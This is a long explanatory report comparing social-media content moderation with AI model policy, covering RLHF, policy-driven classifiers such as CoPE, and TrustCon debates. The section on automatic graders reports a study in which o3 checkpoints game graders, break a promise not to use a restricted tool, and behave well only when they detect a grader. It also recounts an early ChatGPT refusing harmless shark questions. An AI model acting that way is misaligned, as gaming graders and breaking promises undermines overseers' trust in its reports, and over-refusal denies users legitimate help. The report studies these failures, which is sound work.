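# What former platform trust-and-safety leaders say social media moderation teaches about AI model policy

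## Platform moderation, AI model policy and the people who have worked on both

Trust and safety is the work of setting and enforcing rules against harmful content and behaviour on an online service. Its best-known part is content moderation, which means deciding what happens to particular posts, images or accounts. Law professors Citron and Waldman write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors on this work. The counterpart at AI developers is AI model policy, the work of setting and enforcing rules for what a model should say and do and what people may use it for.

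Some of the people who wrote and enforced the rules of Facebook and Twitter have since worked at AI companies. Others from the same teams comment on AI from outside. They disagree about how much of platform moderation applies to AI model policy, and their disagreements depend on how each one works.

### How a platform moderates

Moderation starts from a written policy. The public version is usually short, while reviewers work from a longer one that defines terms and settles recurring cases, such as whether a slur breaks the rules when the poster is quoting an insult they received. Applying the policy requires classification, which means sorting each piece of content into a category the policy defines.

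Platforms review a post when a user reports it or when a classifier, software that sorts posts automatically, flags it. A classifier typically scores how likely each post is to break a given rule. The platform may remove the highest-scoring posts at once, send a middle band to human reviewers and leave the rest alone. The cut-offs matter a great deal because violations are rare. Suppose one post in a thousand breaks a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of those posts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million posts, it will flag 900 violations and 9,990 harmless posts. The harmless ones are false positives, a term that also covers harmless requests that an AI system wrongly blocks.

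Human reviewers are there partly to catch such errors, but they have rarely had good conditions for doing so. Brett Levenson went to Facebook in 2019 to lead business integrity and now sells moderation technology. He says in Powered by AI's *The Facebook insider building content moderation for the AI era* (2026) that reviewers had to memorise a 40-page policy, machine-translated into their language, and had about 30 seconds for each item.

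Platforms are now handing much of this work to AI. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said AI was doing half of its content review. Five months later, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported complaints from Meta employees that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while results in a particular language get worse.

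A platform that finds a violation can attach a warning label, reduce a post's reach so that fewer people see it, remove the post, suspend the account for a time or close it for good. Staff from the document-sharing company Scribd report in *Key Learnings from TrustCon 2026* (2026) that reduced reach and other intermediate steps are becoming more common. The user can usually appeal for a second decision. Meta also funds an outside body, the Oversight Board, that rules on a small number of disputed cases. The quality of appeals depends on the staff who handle them, and Meta employees say that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

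All of this happens after someone has posted something. Safety by design comes earlier and means building the product so that harm is less likely. A messaging service that stops new accounts from writing to hundreds of strangers a day has less harassment to moderate, and it can enforce that limit without judging what any message says.

### The parts of AI model policy

Most of the models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can read and follow written instructions. A developer governs such a model mainly through usage rules for customers, written guidance on the model's behaviour, training, and checks on its inputs and outputs.

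Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a revised Usage Policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes three categories of requirement: Universal Standards, High-Risk Use Cases and Additional Guidelines. The revision also adds provisions on weapons development and a Cyber Verification Program for "dual-use" security research, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

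Under rules that Anthropic set out in an earlier update, businesses may use Claude for high-risk purposes, which include legal, financial and employment matters, but if the output goes to consumers, they must keep a human in the loop and disclose that AI is involved. In the version of its *Usage Policy* that was online in June 2026, Anthropic reserved the right to tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate.

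The penalties resemble those on social media. Anthropic could already slow, limit, suspend or end a customer's access, and the November revision added warnings. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, can also withdraw access or impose other penalties. An extract from its policy quoted by ConductAtlas offers an appeal to anyone who thinks the company has made a mistake.

Usage policies govern what people may do with a model. Developers write separate guidance on how the model should answer. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. A usage policy can forbid customers to make chemical weapons, but it gives little help with a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The guidance on behaviour has to cover such questions, where the useful answer contains a little of what a poisoner would want to know.

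Developers build such guidance into the model through training. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the responses that human raters prefer. The model produces two or more responses to the same request, and a rater marks the best one, often following written guidelines. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would choose. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. Developers also replace some of the raters with AI systems that judge responses by written principles. In either case, the model acquires a tendency that is spread across its internal numbers. No part of the finished model looks up a rule before it answers, and a developer cannot change one rule by editing one line.

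Because training is imperfect, developers add checks around the model. One classifier can examine the user's request before it reaches the model, and another can examine the response before it reaches the user. Anthropic's policy before the revision, as ConductAtlas quotes it, provided for blocking or modifying outputs when inputs break the rules. These checks are the part of AI model policy closest to a platform's moderation systems, and they bring the same trade-off, since a filter strict enough to stop every question about lethal doses will also stop a nurse's legitimate question.

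### Six people and their present interests

Dave Willner has the longest record of working on both platform moderation and AI policy. He started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He left in 2013 and later built Airbnb's community policy team. In 2021 he left Airbnb and began working with OpenAI, initially as a consultant and then as its first head of trust and safety, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dave Willner*. He is now a co-founder of Zentropi, according to his biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Zentropi builds classifiers that take a customer's own written policy as input and label content against it, so Willner's view that moderation is fundamentally a classification problem also supports his company's product.

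Samidh Chakrabarti shares that interest because he also works on Zentropi's models. He founded and led Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which Tech Policy Press' *Samidh Chakrabarti* describes as responsible for protecting users from "societal-level harms", including in elections. Between Facebook and Zentropi, he was chief product officer of Groq, where he led development of an AI computing platform, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Samidh Chakrabarti*.

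Del Harvey founded Twitter's trust and safety team and led it for 13 years. Before that, she was the law enforcement liaison for a group fighting child sexual exploitation. She now advises and coaches people in the field and chairs the board of the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), according to TSPA's *Our Board*. Both roles give her a stake in the profession staying relevant, though she does not sell moderation software.

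Yoel Roth worked at Twitter for more than seven years and became its head of trust and safety. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he is now senior vice president for trust and safety at Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, and a non-resident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he studies the governance of social media and AI. He is the only one of the six who still runs a platform's trust and safety work day to day.

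Alex Stamos comes from computer security. He was chief security officer of Facebook, where he led the investigation into manipulation of the 2016 US election, and then founding director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Alex Stamos* also lists him as a lecturer at Stanford. In late September 2026 he became chief information security officer of Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will help defend the company and ship new security products.

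Ravi Iyer spent more than four years at Meta in data science, research and product management. He is now managing director of the Neely Center, an institute for ethical leadership at the University of Southern California. He also advises the Minnesota attorney general's office and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Ravi Iyer*.

Only Willner has run trust and safety at a developer of general-purpose AI models. Chakrabarti and Stamos have worked at AI companies, but on computing, classifiers and security. Harvey, Roth and Iyer have first-hand experience of platforms but speak about AI from outside the companies that build it, so they are more reliable about what went wrong at platforms than about what happens inside an AI developer.

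### Why people left the platforms

Platform jobs became scarcer and more exposed around the time AI developers began to need the same skills. Twitter was the most abrupt case. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and Roth left in November. Roth's successor resigned the following June, by which time job cuts and resignations had affected thousands of Twitter workers, as Fortune (2023) reported.

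Other companies followed with less publicity. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), the journalist Casey Newton described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft and the withdrawal of policies against hate speech and propaganda. Newton attributed much of this to political pressure from American conservatives, including attacks in congressional hearings on companies that had discussed content removals with the Biden administration. In July 2026, TikTok reduced its trust and safety staff for the second year running, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).

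The remaining work has also changed. Citron and Waldman argue that the field is turning from a broad effort to keep online spaces healthy into legal compliance and paperwork, and that it only appears to be collapsing. Newton partly blames the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires platforms to undergo risk audits. One worker at a large platform disagreed in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), saying that the law raises the minimum standard without limiting what platforms can do beyond it, and that the earlier idealism "did not work".

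Meanwhile, AI developers were building their own teams. OpenAI created the post that Willner held, and Anthropic has a Safeguards department. Still, the careers of the six only loosely fit the story of displaced moderators moving to AI companies. Willner began working with OpenAI before the layoffs, and Roth, who left Twitter during the upheaval there, went to a dating company. The pressure to leave platforms was probably stronger for less senior staff. Workers who wrote to Platformer feared that no other platform would hire them if they criticised their employer, and several mentioned the harassment Roth suffered after quitting.

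People who move from platforms to AI also remain involved in political disputes. In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. In an X post, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) accused the platforms' old teams of censoring conservatives and predicted that the evaluators would do the same more subtly.

### TrustCon

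The profession's main gathering is TrustCon, the TSPA's annual conference, which brings together platform staff, regulators and companies that sell moderation tools. The fifth took place in San Francisco on 20–22 July 2026, with nearly 180 sessions by Scribd's count. *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (Magid, 2026) put attendance at nearly 1,400, about the same as the year before, when *TrustCon 2025* (TSPA, 2025) counted 1,384 people from more than 400 companies. Steady attendance is a poor measure of the health of platform teams, however, because vendors and AI companies attend too.

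Magid, a journalist who has written about online safety since 1994, found many attendees working on AI. One session open to him featured Harvey and David Orr, Anthropic's head of Safeguards, but many others were closed to the press. In closed sessions, people can describe failures that their employers would not want in print, but the public doesn't hear the most candid comparisons between platforms and AI models. Outsiders have press reports like Magid's, summaries by companies that attended, and a few recordings, such as the discussion with Roth in Safe Space's *TrustCon Roundtable*. These sources feature fewer current staff from the big platforms and AI developers than people who have left or have something to sell.

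## The case that AI model policy continues platform moderation

Willner made the most detailed case for treating AI model policy as a continuation of moderation in a talk at Harvard in March 2024. By then he had left OpenAI and was a fellow at Stanford, where he and Chakrabarti were training small language models to moderate content. Most of the talk was about using AI as a moderator, and he compared moderation to AI training as an aside. The transcript is in Prithvi Iyer's *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (2024).

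### Willner's argument

Willner first asked why moderation goes so badly, and he thought the main reason was that platforms are bad at the central task, whatever their motives. He compared the usual discussion to theologians' debates about the problem of evil, with people asking why bad things happen to Facebook's users if Mark Zuckerberg is good and controls the site. People usually answer by questioning whether Zuckerberg is good, while Willner questioned how much control he has.

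That task is classification, which Willner separated from the choice of values, or deciding what a platform should allow. Values get most of the public attention because everyone has opinions about them, but in several well-known controversies there was little dispute about the aim. When critics attacked Facebook around 2009 and 2010 over its handling of breastfeeding photos, Willner found it difficult to get reviewers to distinguish breastfeeding from other nudity consistently, not to decide the policy. Slurs pose a similar problem. Most people accept that members of a group may use a slur among themselves, but a reviewer looking at one post rarely knows who belongs to the group or whom the poster is addressing.

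Human reviewers classify content badly for ordinary reasons. Willner thought a usable policy could run to perhaps six pages, because few people can apply a hundred-page document while making a thousand decisions a day. Reviewers read the rules, form a rough idea of them and follow that idea until a manager objects. They also leave, because much of the work is dull and the pay is poor. On Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams, the average worker stayed about nine months.

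Conventional classifiers have these problems too. Companies train them to predict reviewers' decisions, so they reproduce the reviewers' inconsistency. They also give a score without a reason, and they need thousands of new examples after each policy change.

Willner then applied this argument to AI models, saying, "It's all the same stuff." In reinforcement learning, as he described it, a developer collects examples of desirable responses and adjusts the model to behave more like them. Deciding which responses are desirable is also classification. People do it in RLHF, and another model does it where developers use AI raters. A model trained on inconsistent or crude classifications will therefore behave inconsistently or crudely. The remaining safeguards, the filters on inputs and outputs, are moderation in the familiar sense.

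### The evidence from Facebook and ChatGPT

Willner supported the argument with stories from his own career. They are recollections, told years after most of the events, and not published studies.

The most striking example concerns child sexual abuse images. Facebook was building databases for PhotoDNA, software that recognises copies of known images, and asked 12 full-time employees to sort material independently. They had to decide only whether to report each item to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. All 12 had been making these reports for a year, but they agreed only about 40% of the time.

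Willner gave the figure without explaining how the group measured agreement. It probably means that all 12 employees gave the same answer for about 40% of the images. It can't be the average agreement between pairs, because when 12 people answer yes or no, pairs agree at least 45% of the time on average, even if the group splits six against six on every image. If the figure does mean unanimous agreement, the individuals may have been fairly reliable, since all 12 would agree on about 42% of the images if each independently reached the right answer 93% of the time. The story is still good evidence that experienced staff disagreed about very serious material, but it isn't evidence that they were guessing.

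When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules required reviewers to remove a list of particular things and anything else that was "sexually explicit". The reviewers immediately began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands. Facebook's staff had assumed everyone would understand the phrase as they did.

Willner's main AI example was an early version of ChatGPT that refused to give facts about sharks. OpenAI had trained the model to avoid violence so that it would not help plan an attack or describe one graphically, but the training made the model refuse far too widely. Willner was running trust and safety at OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, so he was well placed to know. He also blamed crude classification for Google's Gemini producing pictures of racially diverse Nazis, but he was inferring that cause from outside the company.

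The shark story supports his argument less directly than he suggested. Even if OpenAI's raters had sorted every example correctly, marking down only help with violence, the model could still have generalised wrongly if the examples included too few harmless questions about dangerous animals. More consistent raters would not have fixed that. A developer would need to find the gap in the examples, fill it and retrain the model. A human reviewer who misunderstands "sexually explicit" also generalises badly, but a manager can explain the mistake in a sentence.

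### Values, and rules that nobody can enforce

Willner himself described an exception to his claim that classification matters more than values. In October 2025, on Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Moderating is Such Sweet Sorrow*, he discussed Meta's leaked rules on how its chatbots should handle sexual and romantic conversations involving children. He thought even the revised rules were poor, and he couldn't tell what some of their distinctions meant. He guessed that the people who wrote them had looked to fiction for teenagers, which allows some romance, and had not thought through how differently an interactive chatbot works.

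He also said that society had not settled where the line should be, and that Meta faced competing demands that no rule could fully satisfy. Those failures come from disagreement over values, and better sorting would not fix them. In the Harvard talk he had predicted that more accurate moderation would lead to more fighting over values, because companies would actually enforce the rules they chose. His original claim fits breastfeeding photos much better than companion chatbots.

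Willner and Harvey both say a company should not adopt a policy it cannot enforce. Facebook's early definition of art is an example. The company banned nudity, but tourists' albums were full of Michelangelo's *David*, so Willner's team allowed naked figures made of stone, paint, wood or anything else that was not a person. It was a strange definition of art, but reviewers could apply it, if imperfectly. The drawback, Willner told Ctrl-Alt-Speech, was that no photograph could count as art. A reviewer following such a rule would remove the Pulitzer Prize-winning picture of a naked girl after a napalm attack in Vietnam, as Facebook once did.

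The rule applies to AI developers too, although they find out later whether they have broken it. A platform can give a draft policy to a few reviewers and see how they apply it. A developer that forbids help with violence has to train the model and then look for cases it gets wrong. If the developer can't teach the model the distinction it intended, its policy is in practice stricter or looser than the one it wrote.

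AI developers sometimes loosen rules that prove too broad. Stamos notes in a Stanford lecture, *AI Safety Part I* (2026), that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relaxed restrictions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons after finding that the rules blocked legitimate work. Platforms have loosened their rules for the same reason.

In January 2025 Willner made a stronger claim, that chatbot developers have every safeguard available for moderation, plus others. A platform can remove a message that encourages someone to starve themselves and suspend the sender, but it cannot change what the sender is inclined to write. A chatbot's developer can filter messages and suspend accounts too, and can also train the chatbot itself to respond differently.

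Developers can also often see more of the context needed to interpret what people say. Willner said at Harvard that if one person calls another an elephant, the word could mean old, fat, wise or Republican, and a moderator who doesn't know the two people cannot tell which. A chatbot's side of a relationship is largely text that the developer's systems can process. The claim lists the tools correctly, but having more tools does not guarantee better control. Developers lose some of the signals that platforms get from networks of accounts, and training, the extra tool, is the hardest to check.

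### Harvey and Orr at TrustCon

Harvey took a similar position in July 2026, in the TrustCon session with David Orr of Anthropic. According to Magid, she argued that AI safety is the next evolution of trust and safety, not a new discipline. In her view, people in the field have spent years developing policies and systems against spam, abuse and similar harms, and generative AI is the latest and perhaps most complex technology to need those skills.

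Orr's account of Anthropic's work gave her some support. He described threat modelling, in which a company works out who might misuse a product and how before deciding on defences. Anthropic's list runs from sophisticated criminals to what he called "chaos actors", and includes well-meaning people who misuse the model by accident. Each group calls for a different response. A criminal will probably try again after a refusal, so Anthropic may need to investigate the account, while a well-meaning user may only need a clearer answer. A platform's trust and safety team would find both the exercise and the staff familiar. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence among Orr's team.

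Model policy differs from platform moderation in its timing. Orr said that Anthropic prefers to deal with risks before it releases a model, because retraining one later takes a lot of time and resources. Platforms have usually released a feature first and written rules as people abused it, which is partly why reviewers had to keep learning new rules. A developer can still change its filters quickly after release, but a fault in the model's trained behaviour takes longer to correct.

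Speakers at a closed-door TrustCon session argued that social media and gaming had to add safety years after launch, while consumer AI can still build it in from the start, according to k-ID's *Building Safety-by-Design into Consumer AI*. The speakers came from the chatbot company Character.AI and from k-ID itself, which sells age-checking tools, so both had reason to be hopeful about building safety in early.

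### Stamos on users, abusers and models

Stamos has said little in public about how developers should govern their models' answers. Most of his remarks on particular models concern security or trade. On KQED, he discussed the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find software vulnerabilities, and in Hendrix's *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026), he opposed American export controls on two Anthropic models. His most direct statements about governing models' answers are in the slides for his spring 2026 course at Stanford.

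The course starts from a principle he learned at platforms. In a draft textbook, *Fighting the Forever War*, Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn define trust and safety as preventing harm from the "technically correct use of products". The Russian operatives who posed as Americans on Facebook in 2016, for example, used the site as designed, whereas a hacker who breaks into a database makes a system do something its engineers never intended. The book blames such failures on companies that assume people are good and will use a product only as its makers imagined.

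Stamos turns this into a design exercise in *How do Tech Companies Work* (2026). He calls each point where people interact with a product a surface, and teaches that "surfaces are for users and abusers". For each surface, students ask what it allows people to do and how they use it. They examine the actors behind the abuse, their behaviour and the content involved separately. For example, a live video feature lets a user broadcast a concert or an assault, and its designers should consider both before launch.

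He says AI changes the exercise because a generative model is a "creation surface". It produces the harmful content itself, whereas a social network only distributes it, so the actor may be the AI system as well as the user. This is close to Willner's point about training one party to the conversation, but focuses on the risk. Generated images also weaken PhotoDNA, one of the platforms' best tools and the one Willner's colleagues were sorting images for. It recognises copies of pictures already in a database, so it can't match a newly generated one.

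Stamos supports Harvey's claim only in part. In his lecture on AI safety, he says trust and safety workers have decades of experience with problems that the AI safety field "is just discovering". But he also divides AI safety problems into four kinds: systems that pursue the wrong goals, accidents, misuse by people, and effects on society as a whole. He puts trust and safety under misuse, so Harvey's claim would cover only one of the four. Magid paraphrased her, though, and she may have had only misuse in mind.

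Even misuse is partly a security matter as well as a trust and safety one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fraudulent email and gets one has used the product in the technically correct way, but tricking the model into ignoring its training is closer to hacking, and Stamos classes such attacks as AI security. Spreading a rumour on Facebook never required breaking anything. Once a developer trains its model to refuse, however, a determined abuser has to get past the refusal first, so AI model policy draws on computer security more than moderation usually did.

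Stamos agrees with Willner about training. He warns that when an AI system scores a model's answers against written principles, any blind spots in the principles or the scoring system will "propagate through training". He also notes that fewer people have to read disturbing material with this method. Students on a Harvard AI safety course also considered these workers, comparing moderators with people who label AI training data, according to *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies*.

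### Models trained with automatic graders

Willner's account of training was simplified even in 2024. RLHF gives a model good responses to copy, but it also uses a reward model to score new ones. Since 2024, developers have greatly expanded training with automatic graders, programs that score a model's work on tasks such as writing code. The model tries many approaches, and training strengthens those that score well, including some that no person has seen.

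In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated whether such training teaches a model to do what its developer intends or what it believes the grader will reward. Ordinary tests can't separate the two, because a good grader usually rewards what the developer intends.

The researchers therefore made graders' and users' preferences conflict. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while users prefer the longer form. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the first used the compact form in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 points. A model that followed only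 users' preferences would have a gap below zero.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the invented documents set users against developers instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

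| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it had read any of the invented documents, the late version broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate. It became much more honest once it believed that graders wanted honesty, even though it had read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

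These were unfinished versions without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. The upward trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. The method did pass a sensible check, in which the researchers tested a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat its graders. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

Part of Willner's argument still holds despite the change in training methods. An automatic grader is also a classifier, since it sorts responses by whether they earn a reward. If it rewards finished tasks without checking for broken promises, that mistake will shape what the model learns, much as reviewers' mistakes shape what a platform's classifier learns.

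But accurate grading would not solve the whole problem. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can score perfectly by following the grader and then behave differently where nobody is grading. Willner had described human reviewers who similarly learn the rules just well enough to stay out of trouble with their manager. A manager can catch them by rechecking a random sample of their past decisions. That is harder with a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a grader, because a good test result may show only that the model recognised the test. Punishing the bad behaviour may teach it more about what graders reward. The researchers recommend looking for this tendency during training by comparing successive versions of the model, and platform moderation offers little experience with that kind of work.

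## Writing policies that a language model can apply

Willner proposes to remedy inconsistent classification by giving the written policy to a language model. The model can receive the policy in its prompt, the text sent with each request, so changing the rules means editing a document instead of retraining a classifier. For AI developers, this method matters most in the filters around a model.

### The GPT-4 trial

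Willner first tried the method at OpenAI in August 2022, when staff got early access to GPT-4. He says in Prithvi Iyer's transcript of the Harvard talk that within a week or two, he and a couple of engineers got the model's decisions to match his more than 90% of the time.

The 90% score is weak evidence of accuracy because Willner didn't say how many items the team used or how many of them broke a rule. If nine in ten were harmless, a model that approved everything would also have scored 90%. The score also measured agreement with only one policy author, and experienced staff often disagree. An author who dislikes the model's answers can reword the policy until they change, and a high score then shows only that the model applies the policy as that author reads it. Willner recalled that a model's reasoning once changed his mind about a decision.

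He said at the time, in Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation*, that GPT-4 was "probably not" more accurate than he was, but could compete with the median moderator in some categories. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* reports that in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as people with light training and worse than experienced moderators.

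OpenAI published the method in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), which credits Willner among others. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set from the policy without seeing their answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguous wording in the policy and revise it. OpenAI said this cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours.

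### Six tips for the policy's author

In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on their experience to advise people who use off-the-shelf models. The basic method is to put the policy and the content into one prompt and ask the model for a category. This often goes wrong because LLMs lose track of long instructions and lack an intuitive understanding of human norms, so the policy has to spell out what a person would take for granted.

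They recommend writing policies in markdown, which marks headings, bold type and lists in plain text. Training data contains a lot of markdown, and using it seems to help models relate one part of a policy to another. Bolding key terms every time they occur was especially useful.

The order of categories matters because a model tends to check text against them in sequence and stop at the first match. The most common category should therefore come first, and this is usually allowed content. Policy writers can move a category up if missing a violation would be especially harmful. They should also put a narrow category before a broader one that contains it, or the model may label child sexual abuse material as sexual content. The policy should tell the model to reason step by step, and it should explain how each new section relates to the earlier ones.

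The remaining advice is about definitions. Policy writers should define important terms once and build later rules from them. If a hate-speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, a model may leave out gender or include hobbyists. Categories should be narrow, because when a model misapplies a broad one, it's hard to tell which part caused the error. Each category should list what it excludes before what it includes, since most content won't belong in any given category.

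The article has no measurements for any of these tips, but later work supports the advice to be specific. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models more and less detailed versions of the social network Bluesky's moderation policy. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved the main accuracy score by up to 25%.

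### How the definitions decide a case

The sample policy in Willner and Chakrabarti's article sorts text into four categories. HS0 is non-hateful text, HS1 is hate crime text and HS2 is dehumanising text. HS3 covers hateful language within a passage that is not hateful as a whole, such as someone's account of being insulted. The model checks HS0 first and stops if the text fits. Otherwise, it chooses the most severe remaining category that applies.

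Suppose someone posts a call to drive all model-railway enthusiasts out of a town. The policy puts text in category HS0 if it mentions no protected group, or mentions one only neutrally or positively. Protected characteristics include race, nationality, religion and disability, but the policy lists hobbies as non-protected. The model should therefore choose HS0 and stop, however threatening the post is.

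If the post instead calls for driving out Norwegians, HS0 no longer fits because the post mentions a nationality in a hostile way. It falls under HS1, the most severe category, which covers planning, organising or threatening the expulsion of a protected group. Profession is also on the non-protected list, so a call to expel journalists would be HS0. If a company moved profession to the protected list, the same call would become HS1, even if no other line of the policy changed.

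A post labeled HS0 may still be unacceptable. A platform would need a separate policy on threats to catch the attack on the railway enthusiasts, which is one reason to avoid a single long section on prohibited speech.

Even this careful sample has a gap. None of its four categories fits a post that calls Norwegians lazy. The post is a negative mention of a protected group, so it isn't HS0. But it doesn't plan a crime, wish anyone harm or treat anyone as less than human, and there is no surrounding passage to put it in HS3. A human reviewer could ask a manager what to do, but a model will probably pick the nearest category, and two models may pick differently.

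### Training a small model to follow any policy

In 2024 Willner and Chakrabarti thought general-purpose LLMs cost too much per decision and were too slow to check posts in real time. They proposed smaller models that specialise in interpreting policies, and then founded Zentropi to build them. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these models, which they say is about 1% of the size of the leading models. It takes a policy and a piece of text and, in less than a fifth of a second, returns 1 if the text meets the policy's criteria or 0 if it doesn't.

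A model could do well at this task without using the policy, by learning what hate speech usually looks like. To prevent that, the team used Contradictory Example Training, which pairs the same post with policies that require different answers. A condescending remark about women might get a 1 under a broad policy that bans subtle slights against many groups, and a 0 under a narrow one that bans only violent threats against a few. The model has to use the text of the policy to get both right.

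The team covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group, and ended up with roughly 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects.

Such training works only if each policy gives a clear answer for each post. The team checked this using a procedure called Binocular Labeling. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, reword it without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both versions. Different labels suggested that the wording was ambiguous, so people reviewed those posts, corrected the labels and revised the policy. They repeated the process until the two versions produced nearly the same labels.

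This saved a lot of work because people could ignore every post on which the two versions agreed. But if GPT-4 misread both versions in the same way, its mistake went into the training data as a correct answer.

### CoPE's scores

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model catches), and is low if either one is low. The team tested CoPE on posts and policy variations not used in its training. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can also take any policy as a prompt, and with two classifiers that have fixed categories, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma.

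| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, in-house test | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos test | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxic speech, in-house test | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content, in-house test | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm, in-house test | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment, in-house test | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

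CoPE did best on tests that its makers wrote and labelled. On Ethos, the one public test in the table, all four models were within two points of each other. The team also tested violent threats and drug sales, but the paper has no results tables for either. The team tested only in English and did not audit the model's errors across demographic groups. The training method requires policies that different people would apply in nearly the same way, which excludes some of the most disputed subjects.

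GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper came out. Zentropi published newer comparisons in May 2026, in the model card for CoPE's larger successor, *CoPE-B-A4B*. On a relabelled in-house test, the original CoPE scored 81% on hate speech, ten points lower than in the paper, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 91%. The drop suggests that the scores depend heavily on who labels the test and how. It doesn't show that CoPE got worse, because the two tests differ.

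The successor averaged 81% over seven subjects, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, but it scored higher only on toxic speech and violence. Matching a much larger model would still be valuable, because a platform has to check every post. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, confirmed in its own tests that the successor is fast, but said that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for comparing such models.

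CoPE lacks some of what had made LLMs attractive. At Harvard, Willner had argued that a model could record its reasons for every decision, but CoPE returns a single digit without an explanation. It also skips the step-by-step reasoning that he and Chakrabarti had recommended. CoPE answers only yes or no, so a platform would have to split the policy with HS0 to HS3 into several policies. This also makes the model of little use to people who think rules shouldn't be framed as permitted or forbidden.

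Willner and Chakrabarti have a commercial interest in these results. Anyone can download the text version for free, but Zentropi also offers a hosted service and requires a commercial licence for *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the version that handles images and video. OpenAI and SafetyKit supported the original research in kind.

### An hour's work on Grok's undressing requests

In early January 2026, users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis that found Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day.

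Later that month, Willner (2026) described in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* how he built a classifier to block such requests. He told Zentropi's system what he wanted to catch and gave it real requests from X, which an AI agent had collected so that he wouldn't have to read them all. The first draft took half an hour, and refining it took another half hour. By his account, the classifier catches one-word commands such as "strip", coded phrases, hypothetical questions and requests in several languages. It ignores requests to create a sexual image of a fictional character because it covers only changes to pictures of real people.

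Willner published no error rates. He said he had not tried the classifier on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. He still concluded that when platforms fail to prevent this kind of harm, "it's because they've decided not to."

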